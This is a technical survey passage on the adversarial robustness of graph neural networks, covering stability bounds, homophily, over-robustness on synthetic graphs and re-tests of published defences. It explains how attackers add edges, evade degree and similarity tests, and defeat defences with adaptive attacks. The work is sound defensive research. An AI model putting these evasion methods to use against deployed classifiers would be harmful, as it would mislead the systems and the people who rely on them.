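Mallat studied scattering transforms, which resemble CNNs but use fixed filters instead of learned ones. He proved that smoothly warping an image changes their output at most in proportion to how sharply the warp varies. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) proves a counterpart for graphs, in which small changes to the edge weights replace the warp.

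Their networks use polynomial filters, like those of Defferrard and colleagues. A matrix S represents the graph, for example its adjacency matrix or its Laplacian. The filter multiplies each eigenvector pattern of S by h(λ), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and

h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …

Training fixes the curve h, but changing the graph moves the eigenvalues at which the network evaluates it. If every edge weight grows by 1%, an eigenvalue of 0.5 moves to 0.505, but an eigenvalue of 20 moves to 20.2. A filter with a narrow peak at 20 would then miss the pattern it detected before, although the graph has hardly changed. Gama and colleagues therefore require |λh′(λ)| ≤ C for every λ. This allows steep slopes near zero but forces the curve to flatten out at large eigenvalues.

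They write the altered graph, up to a renumbering of its nodes, as

Ŝ = S + ES + SE

where E is an error matrix whose norm is at most ε. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.) Because E multiplies S, weakly connected parts of the graph change less than strongly connected ones. Take a network with L layers, F features in each hidden layer, and a single feature per node as input and output. For an input of length 1, its outputs on the two graphs differ by at most

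2C(1 + δ√N) · L · F^(L−1) · ε

plus terms of order ε². C is the limit on steepness, which training can influence. N is the number of nodes, and δ measures how far the eigenvectors of E are out of line with those of S. It depends on the perturbation and never exceeds 8. The factor L · F^(L−1) reflects how the change spreads through the layers, so the bound gets weaker as the network gets deeper. If all edge weights grow or shrink by nearly the same proportion, the factor 1 + δ√N disappears and the size of the graph no longer matters.

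A filter that is flat at large eigenvalues is stable, but it cannot separate the patterns there. Non-linear functions such as the ReLU help by shifting some of the information to smaller eigenvalues, where stable filters can detect it. Mallat's analysis explains scattering transforms in the same way, and Gama and colleagues argue that it also applies to CNNs because the architectures are similar. The analogy between GNNs and CNNs therefore holds well for small deformations.

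### Why the bound does not cover added edges

Gama and colleagues were concerned with estimation errors and changing graphs "instead of crafted attacks". An upper bound also holds for a crafted change if it is small enough, but adding an edge to an unweighted graph is not a small change. It turns two entries of the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1, so the difference between the old and new matrices has norm 1. At that size, the neglected terms of order ε² could be as large as the bound.

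The norm of a change also doesn't measure how much of an attacker's budget it uses. A thousand new edges that share no nodes have norm 1, the same as a single edge, while four new edges at one node have norm 2.

The GCN's normalised matrix Â makes the change smaller. Linking two nodes that have three links each changes Â by a matrix of norm about 0.26. For plain differences like this one, Gama and colleagues bound the change in a single filter by C(1 + δ√N)ε, again without the ε² terms. The GCN's filter is Â, so C is 1. On a graph the size of Cora, with δ at its maximum, the bound is about 108. The filter actually changes by about 0.26, and no two filters that meet the theorem's conditions can differ by more than 2. Gama and colleagues call their bound quite loose, and their experiment on movie recommendations confirmed this. In the same experiment, penalising steep filters during training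 made the network more stable.

Even a tight bound of this kind would not protect an individual node, because it limits the change in the whole graph's output. If each of Cora's 2,708 nodes carries the value 1, the input has length 52. A bound of 1% then allows a total change of 0.52. All of that change could fall on one node, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one account.

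Mallat's theorem is similarly limited for images because it covers smooth deformations, while the fast gradient sign method moves each pixel value up or down separately. A network can therefore be stable to deformations and still have adversarial examples, whether it works on pictures or on graphs.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, come closer to describing an attack by bounding the change in a filter's output when edges are added or removed. Their bound uses the degrees of the nodes at the ends of those edges and how close together the edges lie. Closeness could matter because four edges at one node give twice the norm of four scattered ones, as shown above. Degrees matter because normalisation gives less weight to links between high-degree nodes. A new link between two nodes with three links each adds an entry of 0.2 to Â, but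 between two nodes with 99 links each it adds only 0.01.

### How many neighbours it takes to break an average

Chen and colleagues judge a single aggregation step by its breakdown point, which they define as the smallest share of added values that can push the result arbitrarily far. For a weighted mean of n values, one extreme added value is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. For a median, it is 1/2.

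Suppose a node and its two neighbours each score +1 for the correct class, and the layer takes their plain average. If an attacker adds a neighbour with score x, the mean becomes (3 + x)/4, which is negative if x is below −3. The median of the four values is still 1, and it stays at 1 if the attacker adds a second such neighbour. With a third, the median becomes the average of +1 and a score below −3, which is negative. If the added neighbours scored between −1 and 0, the attacker would need four. Chen and colleagues also consider a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values at both ends. If it discards a quarter of the values at each end, rounded down, two added neighbours with scores below −3 are enough to make it negative.

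The breakdown point is a poor guide to which nodes are most at risk. For the mean, it falls as a node gains neighbours, which suggests that well-connected nodes are more fragile, but this is because the definition allows an added value of any size. If no node can score below −4, one new edge is still enough to turn the mean negative for a node with two neighbours, but a node with 11 neighbours needs four and a node with 99 needs 26.

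In a GCN, too, one edge has less effect on a well-connected node. Suppose a node's neighbours all have three links each, and the attacker links the node to another that has no other links. If the node had three neighbours before the attack, the new neighbour receives 27% of the total weight in the sum. If it had 99, the new neighbour receives 1.4%.

Chen and colleagues found that a high degree did not always protect a node. They trained a two-layer GCN, kept its weights fixed, and tried every possible single-edge change at every node. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose predicted class they could change this way.

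| Graph | Adding one edge | Removing one edge |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% |
| Citeseer | 84.66% | 13.77% |

Every node that could be broken by removing an edge could also be broken by adding one. One of the vulnerable nodes in Cora had 12 links, and every node within two steps of it belonged to its own class. An attacker who can choose from thousands of nodes can evidently often find one extreme enough to outweigh the existing neighbours, so allowing extreme values is less unrealistic than it sounds. However, the test did not limit changes to the degree distribution as Nettack does, and a real attacker might not be able to add some of the edges unnoticed.

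GNNs and CNNs both rely on weighted sums, which have a low breakdown point, so a single input with an unlimited value can overwhelm the result. An attacker can add terms to the sum in a GNN but not in a CNN, where a three-by-three patch always has nine pixels. Pixel values also have a fixed range, which limits how much each one can change the sum.

### Effective attacks and homophily

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out which new neighbours do harm. They measured homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. This share is high in Cora, a homophilous graph, while predator–prey networks are mostly heterophilous.

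In the proof's simplified setting, the model is a two-layer linear GNN with fixed weights that takes an unweighted average over each node and its neighbours. Each node's features combine a signal of its class with a uniform background. All nodes near the target have the same degree and the same mix of classes among their neighbours, and the attacker changes one edge.

In this setting, a change to a homophilous graph reduces the target's margin only if it also reduces homophily, either by adding a link to another class or by removing one within the target's class. Changes at the target do more harm than changes further away. This gives a reason why attacks mostly link dissimilar nodes, as Wu, Wang and colleagues had observed.

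Effective attacks on these graphs commonly reduce homophily, but, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a change can reduce homophily without doing much damage. The random poisoning attack on Cora-ML made only changes that reduce homophily, yet it did far less damage than the meta-gradient attack. Lower homophily is therefore not a measure of an attack's strength.

On a homophilous graph, an attacker reduces the target's margin by linking it to a node of another class. On a heterophilous graph, the harmful link can instead be one to a node of the target's own class, depending on the degrees of both nodes. For example, if there are two classes and the target has ten links, linking it to a node of the other class that has only one link still reduces the margin. But if the node being linked to the target also has ten links, and fewer than 40% of edges join nodes of the same class, the attacker must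 choose a node from the target's own class.

In a heterophilous graph, an attacker can mislead a model that averages twice by linking the target to a well-connected node of the target's own class. The first averaging makes that node look mostly like its neighbours, which belong to the other class, and the second passes those features on to the target. A node with few links keeps more of its own features, so linking the target to such a node in the same class still adds evidence for the true class.

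Zhu and colleagues also prove that a layer can limit the damage by weighting a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. Attacks that change only the edges cannot alter a node's own features. Suppose an attacker adds a fourth neighbour to a node that has three. If the layer takes a plain average of the node and its neighbours, the added neighbour gets a weight of 1/5. If the layer reserves half the weight for the node itself, the added neighbour gets only 1/8. The proof assumes that edges join nodes of the same class more often than they would by chance.

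GraphSAGE has this design, but it was not consistently safer than the GCN in the comparisons of architectures. The theorem covers two linear layers that are otherwise identical, so it does not predict how two networks with different designs and training will rank.

Because a picture has no edges to rewire, this part of the theory applies only to graphs.

### Bounds on error under attack

A model may withstand attacks on its training data but fail under attack on new data. Generalisation bounds limit this gap. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, derive one for GCNs that classify whole graphs, for example molecules, rather than single nodes. With high probability, the error rate under attack on new graphs exceeds the corresponding rate on the training graphs by at most an amount of order

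√( [(B + ε)² l² h log(lh) Φ + log(ml/p)] / (γ² m) )

Here m is the number of training graphs, l the number of layers and h the width of the widest layer. B limits the norm of the feature matrix, ε limits how much the attacker can change it, and p is the probability that the bound fails. The training error counts a prediction as correct only if its margin under attack is greater than γ. The weights enter through

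Φ = (‖W₁‖² · … · ‖W_l‖²) · (‖W₁‖_F²/‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_l‖_F²/‖W_l‖²)

where ‖W‖ is the norm of a layer's weight matrix and ‖W‖_F² is the sum of its squared entries. The first factor dominates when the weights are large. If each of three layers can double the length of a vector, it contributes 64 to Φ and so a factor of 8 after the square root. The attack itself contributes less. With B = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is at most 10% larger than it would be without an attack.

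Sun and Lin point out that Neyshabur and colleagues' earlier bound for ordinary deep networks contains the same Φ and depends on depth and width in the same way. Both bounds get worse as the weight matrices amplify their inputs more, which supports the analogy for feature attacks. Abbahaddou limits this amplification by making the weights orthonormal. But these are upper bounds, so their similarity does not show that the two kinds of network are equally fragile in practice.

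The graph no longer appears in the formula because Â never has a norm above 1, even though Sun and Lin allow the attacker to replace the adjacency matrix with any other. They conclude that edge attacks have little effect on the gap between the error on training graphs and the error on new ones. Edge attacks can still raise the error under attack on the training graphs. The bound is the sum of this error and the gap, so an attacker free to rewrite every edge could make the bound too high to be useful.

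*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tightens both this bound and a similar one that Sun and Lin derived for a broader family of GNNs. A model that chooses between K classes has only K outputs, so small changes to one layer's weights can affect them in at most K independent directions. The paper uses this to replace the factor h log(lh) with K. For three layers of width 64 and two classes, the factor drops from about 340 to 2, but both bounds leave out constants, so the exact gain is uncertain.

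Liang and colleagues suggest in their introduction that adversarial changes are even more serious for GNNs than for CNNs because message passing can spread and amplify them, but their theorem does not show this. The theorem uses the same normalised matrix, which cannot increase the overall size of a change to the features, so any amplification in the bound comes from the weights and the non-linear functions. They acknowledge that the bound treats all patterns of edge changes alike and leave a finer analysis of attacks on edges to future work.

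### Symmetries of the task

Counting changed entries in an adjacency matrix can also overstate how much a graph has changed. Suppose three nodes form a line, with links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Swapping the numbers of nodes 2 and 3 gives links from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2. In the matrix this looks like one deleted edge and one added edge, but the graph is the same.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, redefine robustness to deal with such cases. They first look for the transformation g that brings the altered input x′ as close as possible to the original x, and only then measure the distance:

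d̂(x, x′) = min_g d(x, g·x′)

The distance d̂ is provably the only one that is unaffected by the transformations, never exceeds the original distance d, and otherwise stays as close to d as possible. If the transformations g are all renumberings of the nodes and d counts changed edges, d̂ is the graph edit distance, the number of edges that must be added or removed to make the two graphs identical apart from their numbering.

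Transforming the input can also change the correct output. For example, if a model predicts a drone's path from its camera footage, the predicted path should turn when the picture turns. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the transformation in the output before comparing predictions. They count a prediction as robust if no small change to the input, followed by any of these transformations, moves it by more than a set amount after the transformation is undone.

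The definition also extends existing certificates. Gama and colleagues proved that renumbering a graph's nodes only renumbers a GNN's outputs in the same way. A certificate that covers any three changed edges therefore also covers every graph within an edit distance of three, however its nodes are numbered. Schuchardt and colleagues generalise such certificates so that users can weight added and removed edges differently. This suits GCNs, which are usually more vulnerable to added edges than to removed ones.

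The same reasoning applies to images, where a convolutional layer's output shifts along with the picture. An ordinary CNN has no such symmetry under rotation, so a certificate for small pixel changes would not extend to rotated pictures. Whether the certificate should cover rotation depends on the task. Rotating a microscope image does not change which parts are cell nuclei, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9.

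Using symmetry in this way extends a certificate to more inputs, but it does not make a GCN less sensitive to a new link. Symmetry also determines the correct label only for changes that renumber the graph's nodes and leave it otherwise the same, so it cannot establish whether a paper with three new citations to another field still belongs to its old class.

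## Whether a few changed edges leave the right answer unchanged

An altered graph is an adversarial example only if the right answer stays the same, which people can seldom check by eye. Most research on attacks assumes the answer stays the same if the attacker changes few edges. But most nodes have few edges. Nettack lets an attacker change as many edges as the target node has, plus two, which in a citation graph is enough to delete every link a paper has and add two new ones.

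In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues used synthetic graphs to test the assumption that a few changed edges leave the right answer unchanged. They chose the probabilities used to generate the graphs, so they could calculate the right answer before and after an attack.

### Synthetic graphs with a known best answer

The graphs come from a contextual stochastic block model, which adds nodes one at a time. For each new node, the model

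1. picks one of two classes with equal probability;
2. draws the node's features from a normal distribution centred on the mean of that class;
3. links the node to each earlier node with probability p if they share a class and q if they do not.

With p at 0.63%, q at 0.15% and 1,000 nodes, a node has on average about 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, almost exactly as in Cora. K is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. The features are nearly useless for telling the classes apart at K = 0.1 and nearly always sufficient at K = 5. For each K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs, trained models on them, and then added new nodes one at a time as targets.

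If p, q and the feature distributions are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for a new node, given its features, its links and the other nodes' classes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

If the two classes are equally large, each link to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 4.2. Suppose a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, and its features are exactly average for its class. At K = 1, those features multiply the odds by about 1.65. The link to the other class cancels one of the three, so the odds for the node's own class are 4.2 × 4.2 × 1.65, or about 29 to 1. Adding two links to the other class reduces the odds to 1.65 to 1. Adding a third reduces them to 0.39 to 1, so the Bayes classifier picks the other class. Deleting a link to the node's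 own class has the same effect as adding one to the other class.

### Adversarial and over-robust changes

The Bayes classifier serves as the reference for the right answer. Gosch and colleagues define two kinds of altered graph, each by three conditions:

| | Adversarial graph | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Model agrees with the reference | Model agrees with the reference |
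| Reference after the change | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
| Model after the change | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |

In the example, a model that switches classes after two new links makes an adversarial error, and a model that still gives the old class after three is over-robust.

A classifier that gives every node the same class shows why both definitions are useful. No attack can change its predictions, so it has no adversarial examples and looks perfectly robust. But it is over-robust wherever an attack changes the correct class of a node it had classified correctly.

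### How often the budget allows a different right answer

Gosch and colleagues linked each target to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The last two columns give the percentage of targets whose prediction changed.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Budget: degree | Budget: degree plus two |
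|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, the budget allows at least one graph with a different right answer for 99.4% of targets. This figure doesn't measure how many of the allowed graphs have a different right answer, or how many attacks fail to produce true adversarial examples. An attacker may fool a model by changing one or two edges, well before the right answer changes.

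A figure this high follows almost directly from the budget. A node gains two more links to the other class than it had links before, so its own class remains the right answer only if its features favour that class by about 18 to 1. At K = 1, fewer than 1% of nodes have such features.

### Over-robustness by model

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the nodes. They then calculate the share of this robustness that lies beyond the point where the right answer changes. For example, if a model withstands four changes at a node but the right answer changes at the third, half of its robustness there is over-robustness.

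The result depends heavily on the attack. One attack, designed to expose over-robustness, links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like the target's. The Bayes classifier is given the classes of these nodes, so their misleading features don't affect its prediction. A GNN is given only their features, so a new neighbour that resembles the target is unlikely to change its prediction.

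The table shows over-robustness at K = 1 with a budget equal to the target's degree. The attack in the last column, GR-BCD, uses gradients from the target model instead of a surrogate.

| Model | Similar-looking neighbours | Same, with label propagation | Nettack | Same, with label propagation | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 25.7% | 19.3% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| SGC | 23.9% | 17.3% | 2.9% | 1.1% | – |
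| APPNP | 24.3% | 18.2% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| GAT | 26.6% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 26.8% | 18.6% | 15.7% | 7.1% | – |
| Fully connected network | 30.7% | 15.2% | 28.4% | 10.2% | – |
| Label propagation alone | 11.3% | – | 5.6% | – | – |

The fully connected network ignores edges, so no edge attack changes its predictions. Its over-robustness of 30.7% is the most that the first attack could reveal in any model, and all the GNNs come close to it. The figures are higher when the features are less informative, reaching 30.3% for the GCN at K = 0.5.

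Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the GCN's prediction usually changes before the right answer does, so little of its measured robustness is over-robustness, meaning that it keeps its prediction after the right answer has changed. The same GCN can therefore be too sensitive to new neighbours that look distinctive and not sensitive enough to those that look familiar.

Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between models. When Gosch and colleagues added random links to nodes of the other class, label propagation looked like the least robust method by the usual measure. Once they discounted robustness that persisted after the right answer had changed, label propagation was the most robust for K up to 0.5. With strong attacks, the two measures ranked the models similarly.

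### Adding label propagation

A GCN's training uses the known labels, but its predictions use only features and edges. Label propagation spreads the known labels themselves along the edges by repeating

F ← α D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) F + (1 − α) Y

F has a row of class scores for each node, and Y contains the known labels. α sets the weight given to the neighbours' scores. To combine the method with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of Y for unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities. A neighbour with a known label from the other class now shifts the target's scores towards that class, whatever the neighbour's features.

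Besides reducing over-robustness, label propagation raised the GCN's accuracy at K = 1 from 81.2% to 87.6%, where the best possible is 91.7%. It can lower accuracy slightly where features are very informative, and at K = 3 accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.2%. Label propagation also often improved adversarial robustness, as long as the edges mattered. The most robust combination under Nettack was a fully connected network followed by label propagation, with no GNN.

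Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what the attacker is doing. Gosch and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over an honest account and tries to hide the malicious activity that follows. In that case the right answer has changed, and the model should change its prediction. But when a spammer befriends honest users, the right answer stays the same. The Bayes classifier would still change its answer, because it assumes that links arise from the data-generating model's probabilities and not by design, while an over-robust model would stay correct.

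### Over-invariance in image classifiers

Image classifiers can make the same kind of error, and for images, people can supply the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits just enough to turn them into other digits. Their program looked for a similar image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied over some of the differences. Forty people then labelled the results. With about 26 pixels changed, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images.

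On images whose human label had changed in this way, an undefended network agreed with the new label 80% of the time, compared with 38% to 58% for three defended networks. Networks trained to withstand larger perturbations did worse on these images. One defended network was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming that the changes did not alter the right answers. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

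The problem arises because the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate whether it alters the right answer. Painting a pineapple over a goldfinch can be as large a change as adding invisible noise, measured by the sum of squared pixel differences. A network whose answer stays the same under all changes of that size must still label the image a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a measure one could classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Counting edges has the same flaw on graphs. In the worked example, three new edges to the other class changed the right answer, while three to the node's own class would only have strengthened the original one.

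The usual budgets for photographs, however, are further from the point where the right answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 per pixel could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, and a pattern of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. RobustBench's budgets are a quarter of those sizes. On the synthetic graphs, a usual budget goes past the point where the right answer changes for nearly every node when features are weak. GNNs are also over-robust without any defence. In the MNIST tests, defences made over-robustness worse, but the undefended network still agreed with people on only 51% of the successful examples with changes of 0.4.

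### Accuracy and robustness

The best-defended image classifiers label fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary classifiers do, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Gosch and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues (2019) among those who proposed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and Suggala and colleagues (2019), who found no trade-off when adversarial examples are defined as changes that leave the right answer the same.

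Gosch and colleagues prove a similar result for a single node newly added to a graph. They add up three quantities:

- how often the model misclassifies the new node;
- how often an attacker could turn the graph into an adversarial one;
- how often an attacker could turn it into an over-robust example.

When the Bayes classifier is the reference, its own last two terms are zero because a classifier cannot disagree with itself. It also has the lowest possible error rate. Any model that differs from it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher error rate, which the other two terms cannot offset. The Bayes classifier therefore has the smallest total, whatever weight the two kinds of robustness get.

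A classifier with no adversarial or over-robust examples is not necessarily accurate. One that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer is as inaccurate as possible, but it has no such examples because both kinds require the classifier to be right before the graph is changed.

The proof shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, if the budget excludes changes that alter the right answer. It assumes that the Bayes classifier is among the models that training can choose from, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can represent it. The result is consistent with the accuracy losses on images, where developers train imperfect networks on limited data to resist every change of a given size.

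### Tests of unnoticeable change

Some researchers try to exclude such changes with statistical tests. The best known is Nettack's limit on the degree distribution, but an attacker can satisfy it while rewiring the whole graph. For example, an attacker can take a link between two nodes of class A and another between two nodes of class B, and swap their ends so that both links join A to B while every node keeps its degree. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeating this can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one with exactly the same degree distribution. In a second set of synthetic graphs, whose degrees followed a power law, switching Nettack's test on or off made almost no difference to over-robustness.

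An attacker can also evade a test of degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, by swapping only links between nodes with matching degrees.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) instead compares each node's features with those of its neighbours and limits how far an attack may shift the distribution of these similarities. The limit is aimed at attackers who inject new nodes with invented features. Changes to existing edges barely affect the distribution, and Gosch and colleagues argue that linking a node to similar-looking nodes of another class would usually stay within the limit. Injection attacks can also stay within it if the new nodes are real. Foth and colleagues attacked retweet graphs by adding users from other graphs, and even a budget of 25% of the edges caused no marked shift in the distribution.

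In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how easily attackers can evade four such tests on Cora. They computed four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed and kept those that affected the test score least. This cut the test scores by 64% to 100%, while reducing the attack's effect by at most two percentage points. None of the tests flagged this kind of attack as statistically significant until the attacker had changed more than 10% of the edges.

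As a replacement, Jo and colleagues train a GNN to score how suspicious each edge looks. An attack counts as noticeable if its edges score as more suspicious than the original ones. This scorer identified attack edges better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 comparisons. However, it doesn't measure whether an edge changes the right answer, since a defender may miss an edge that does and easily spot one that doesn't.

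*AHSG* (2024) aims to preserve a graph's meaning by limiting how far an attack may move the internal representations that a model computes. But this relies on those representations to detect a change in meaning, and over-robustness shows that a model can miss one.

### From synthetic graphs to real ones

Real graphs have no known Bayes classifier, and Jo and colleagues call extending the analysis to them "non-trivial". The synthetic graphs match Cora's average numbers of links within and between classes, but they have two classes instead of seven, and 21 continuous features instead of 1,433 based on words.

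Gosch and colleagues therefore looked for indirect signs. They trained a GCN on Cora-ML and linked each test paper to similar-looking papers from a single other class until the prediction changed. Among papers that started with one link, the median paper kept its predicted class through more than ten added links. Adding label propagation made such persistent predictions much less common and barely changed accuracy, which was 86.7% compared with 87.1% without it. Results were similar on other citation networks.

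Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the predictions hardest to change are over-robust. A paper's words may identify its subject so clearly that no number of citations should change the answer, as happens in the synthetic graphs at K = 5. The words in Cora are not usually that informative, since a neural network that ignored the edges did far worse there than a GCN.

An earlier exhaustive search on Cora found that adding a single edge could change a GCN's prediction for almost 80% of nodes. In the synthetic graphs, one edge changed the right answer for only 9.1% of nodes at K = 1, and for 14.3% even when the features were nearly useless. If Cora is at all similar to these graphs, most of the GCN's one-edge failures on it are true adversarial examples.

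Nettack's near-total success on Cora-ML is harder to interpret because the attack used its full budget. When Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with the same budget, fully used, at K = 1, the right answer changed for 90.1% of targets. Zügner and colleagues may therefore have counted some reasonable answers to a changed graph as errors, although the GCN may already have failed after fewer changes.

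## Whether defences fail and succeed in the same way

If GNNs and CNNs share a weakness, similar defences should help both, and their designers should make similar mistakes. The prediction about mistakes has held up well. Whether similar defences help both is harder to judge, because the defence that works best on images did little for graphs until researchers changed both the test and the model.

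### How graph defences work

Most graph defences try to reduce the influence of edges that an attacker may have added. The simplest removes suspect edges before training. Because attacks mostly link dissimilar nodes, Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed Jaccard-GCN, which deletes every edge between papers whose Jaccard index is below a threshold. It then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining edges. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, it would delete both links that Nettack added to node 200, since they led to papers that shared no words with it. It could not restore the genuine link that Nettack removed, and it would delete genuine citations between papers that share few words.

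SVD-GCN cleans the adjacency matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, each with a strength, and SVD-GCN keeps only the r strongest:

A ≈ U_r S_r V_rᵀ

The columns of U_r and V_r describe the patterns, and S_r contains their strengths. A large group of papers that often cite each other forms a strong pattern, while a stray link between two groups contributes mainly to weak ones. The designers had noticed that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weak patterns. ProGNN goes further and learns a new adjacency matrix along with the GCN's weights. Its loss penalises matrices that differ too much from the original, contain many edges or many patterns, or join nodes with dissimilar features.

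Other defences leave the edges in place and give suspect neighbours less weight inside the network, much as attention does. Before each layer, GNNGuard compares the current representations of each pair of linked nodes. It gives similar neighbours more weight and ignores those whose cosine similarity is below 0.1. RGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance for every feature, and gives less weight to features with a high variance.

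Robust aggregation replaces the weighted mean, which a single extreme neighbour can dominate. Soft-Median-GDC finds the median of the neighbours' features, then multiplies each neighbour's usual weight by a factor that shrinks with its distance from that median. For example, four equally weighted values of 1, 1, 1 and −3 have a mean of 0 and a median of 1. If the factor is e^(−distance), the outlier, at a distance of 4, keeps less than 1% of the total weight, and the new average is about 0.98. Unlike an exact median, this average changes smoothly, which makes the network easier to train.

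GRAND changes the training instead. It repeatedly sets all the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero, spreads the remaining features along the edges, and trains the network to give similar predictions each time.

Several of these methods depend on the features of a particular attack. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks*, Xie, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out that low-rank cleaning relies on a trace that Nettack leaves in the matrix, and Jaccard-GCN on homophily. They therefore use a search program to choose and combine defensive operations for each graph. They report that, under attack, the resulting networks are 12.1% to 23.4% more accurate than hand-designed defences and other automated designs. But a defence chosen for its performance against sample attacks may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

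### Published defences under adaptive attack

Image researchers had already learned to distrust tests that use only standard attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for denying the attacker a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

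The share of new image defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that all were weaker than their designers had claimed and most were no better than a baseline model. The designers had often reused adaptive attacks that worked against an earlier defence without fitting them to the new one.

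Graph research was several years behind research on convolutional networks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none of the designers had used adaptive attacks. Most had computed an attack on an undefended GCN and checked whether it also worked on the defended model. Mujkanovic's team designed new attacks for seven defences: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND.

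| Re-test | Kind of network | Defences examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Image | 9 | 6 defeated completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Image | 13 | All weaker than claimed, most no better than a baseline |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | Graph | 7 | Measured robustness 40% lower on average, almost half worse than an undefended GCN |

For attacks on the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted a model's accuracy against the share of edges changed and measured the area between that curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve. Averaged across defences and types of attack, these areas were 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under attacks computed on an ordinary GCN.

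SVD-GCN did worst, with its accuracy on Cora-ML falling below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the edges. Some defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others roughly matched it. GRAND and the soft-median model kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested only seven of the 49 defences, but they chose them before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence of each type. They also adjusted each defence's settings to make it more robust, since many did poorly with the published settings. The main experiments covered only two citation networks, so the figures may differ on other graphs.

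The mistake was therefore the same in both fields, although the defences failed for partly different reasons. Many image defences hid the gradient. Graph defences more often depended on a single property, such as low similarity, that distinguished the edges added by earlier attacks, and an attacker can choose edges without that property. *GPromptShield* (2026) still gives this as the reason most graph defences are less robust than their papers reported. It describes training a detector on many generated attack edges instead, so that nobody has to specify in advance what such an edge looks like.

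Failed defences also differ in how much accuracy they leave. For the seven image defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues report remaining accuracies of 0% for four, 5% and 9% for two, and 55% for one tested on handwritten digits. An undefended GCN usually keeps much more than that when an attacker changes a few per cent of a graph's edges, so a useless graph defence can still leave a fairly accurate model. However, this comparison depends on the attack budgets, which have no common unit for images and graphs. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked nodes one at a time and allowed up to twice as many changes as the node had links, nearly every prediction failed.

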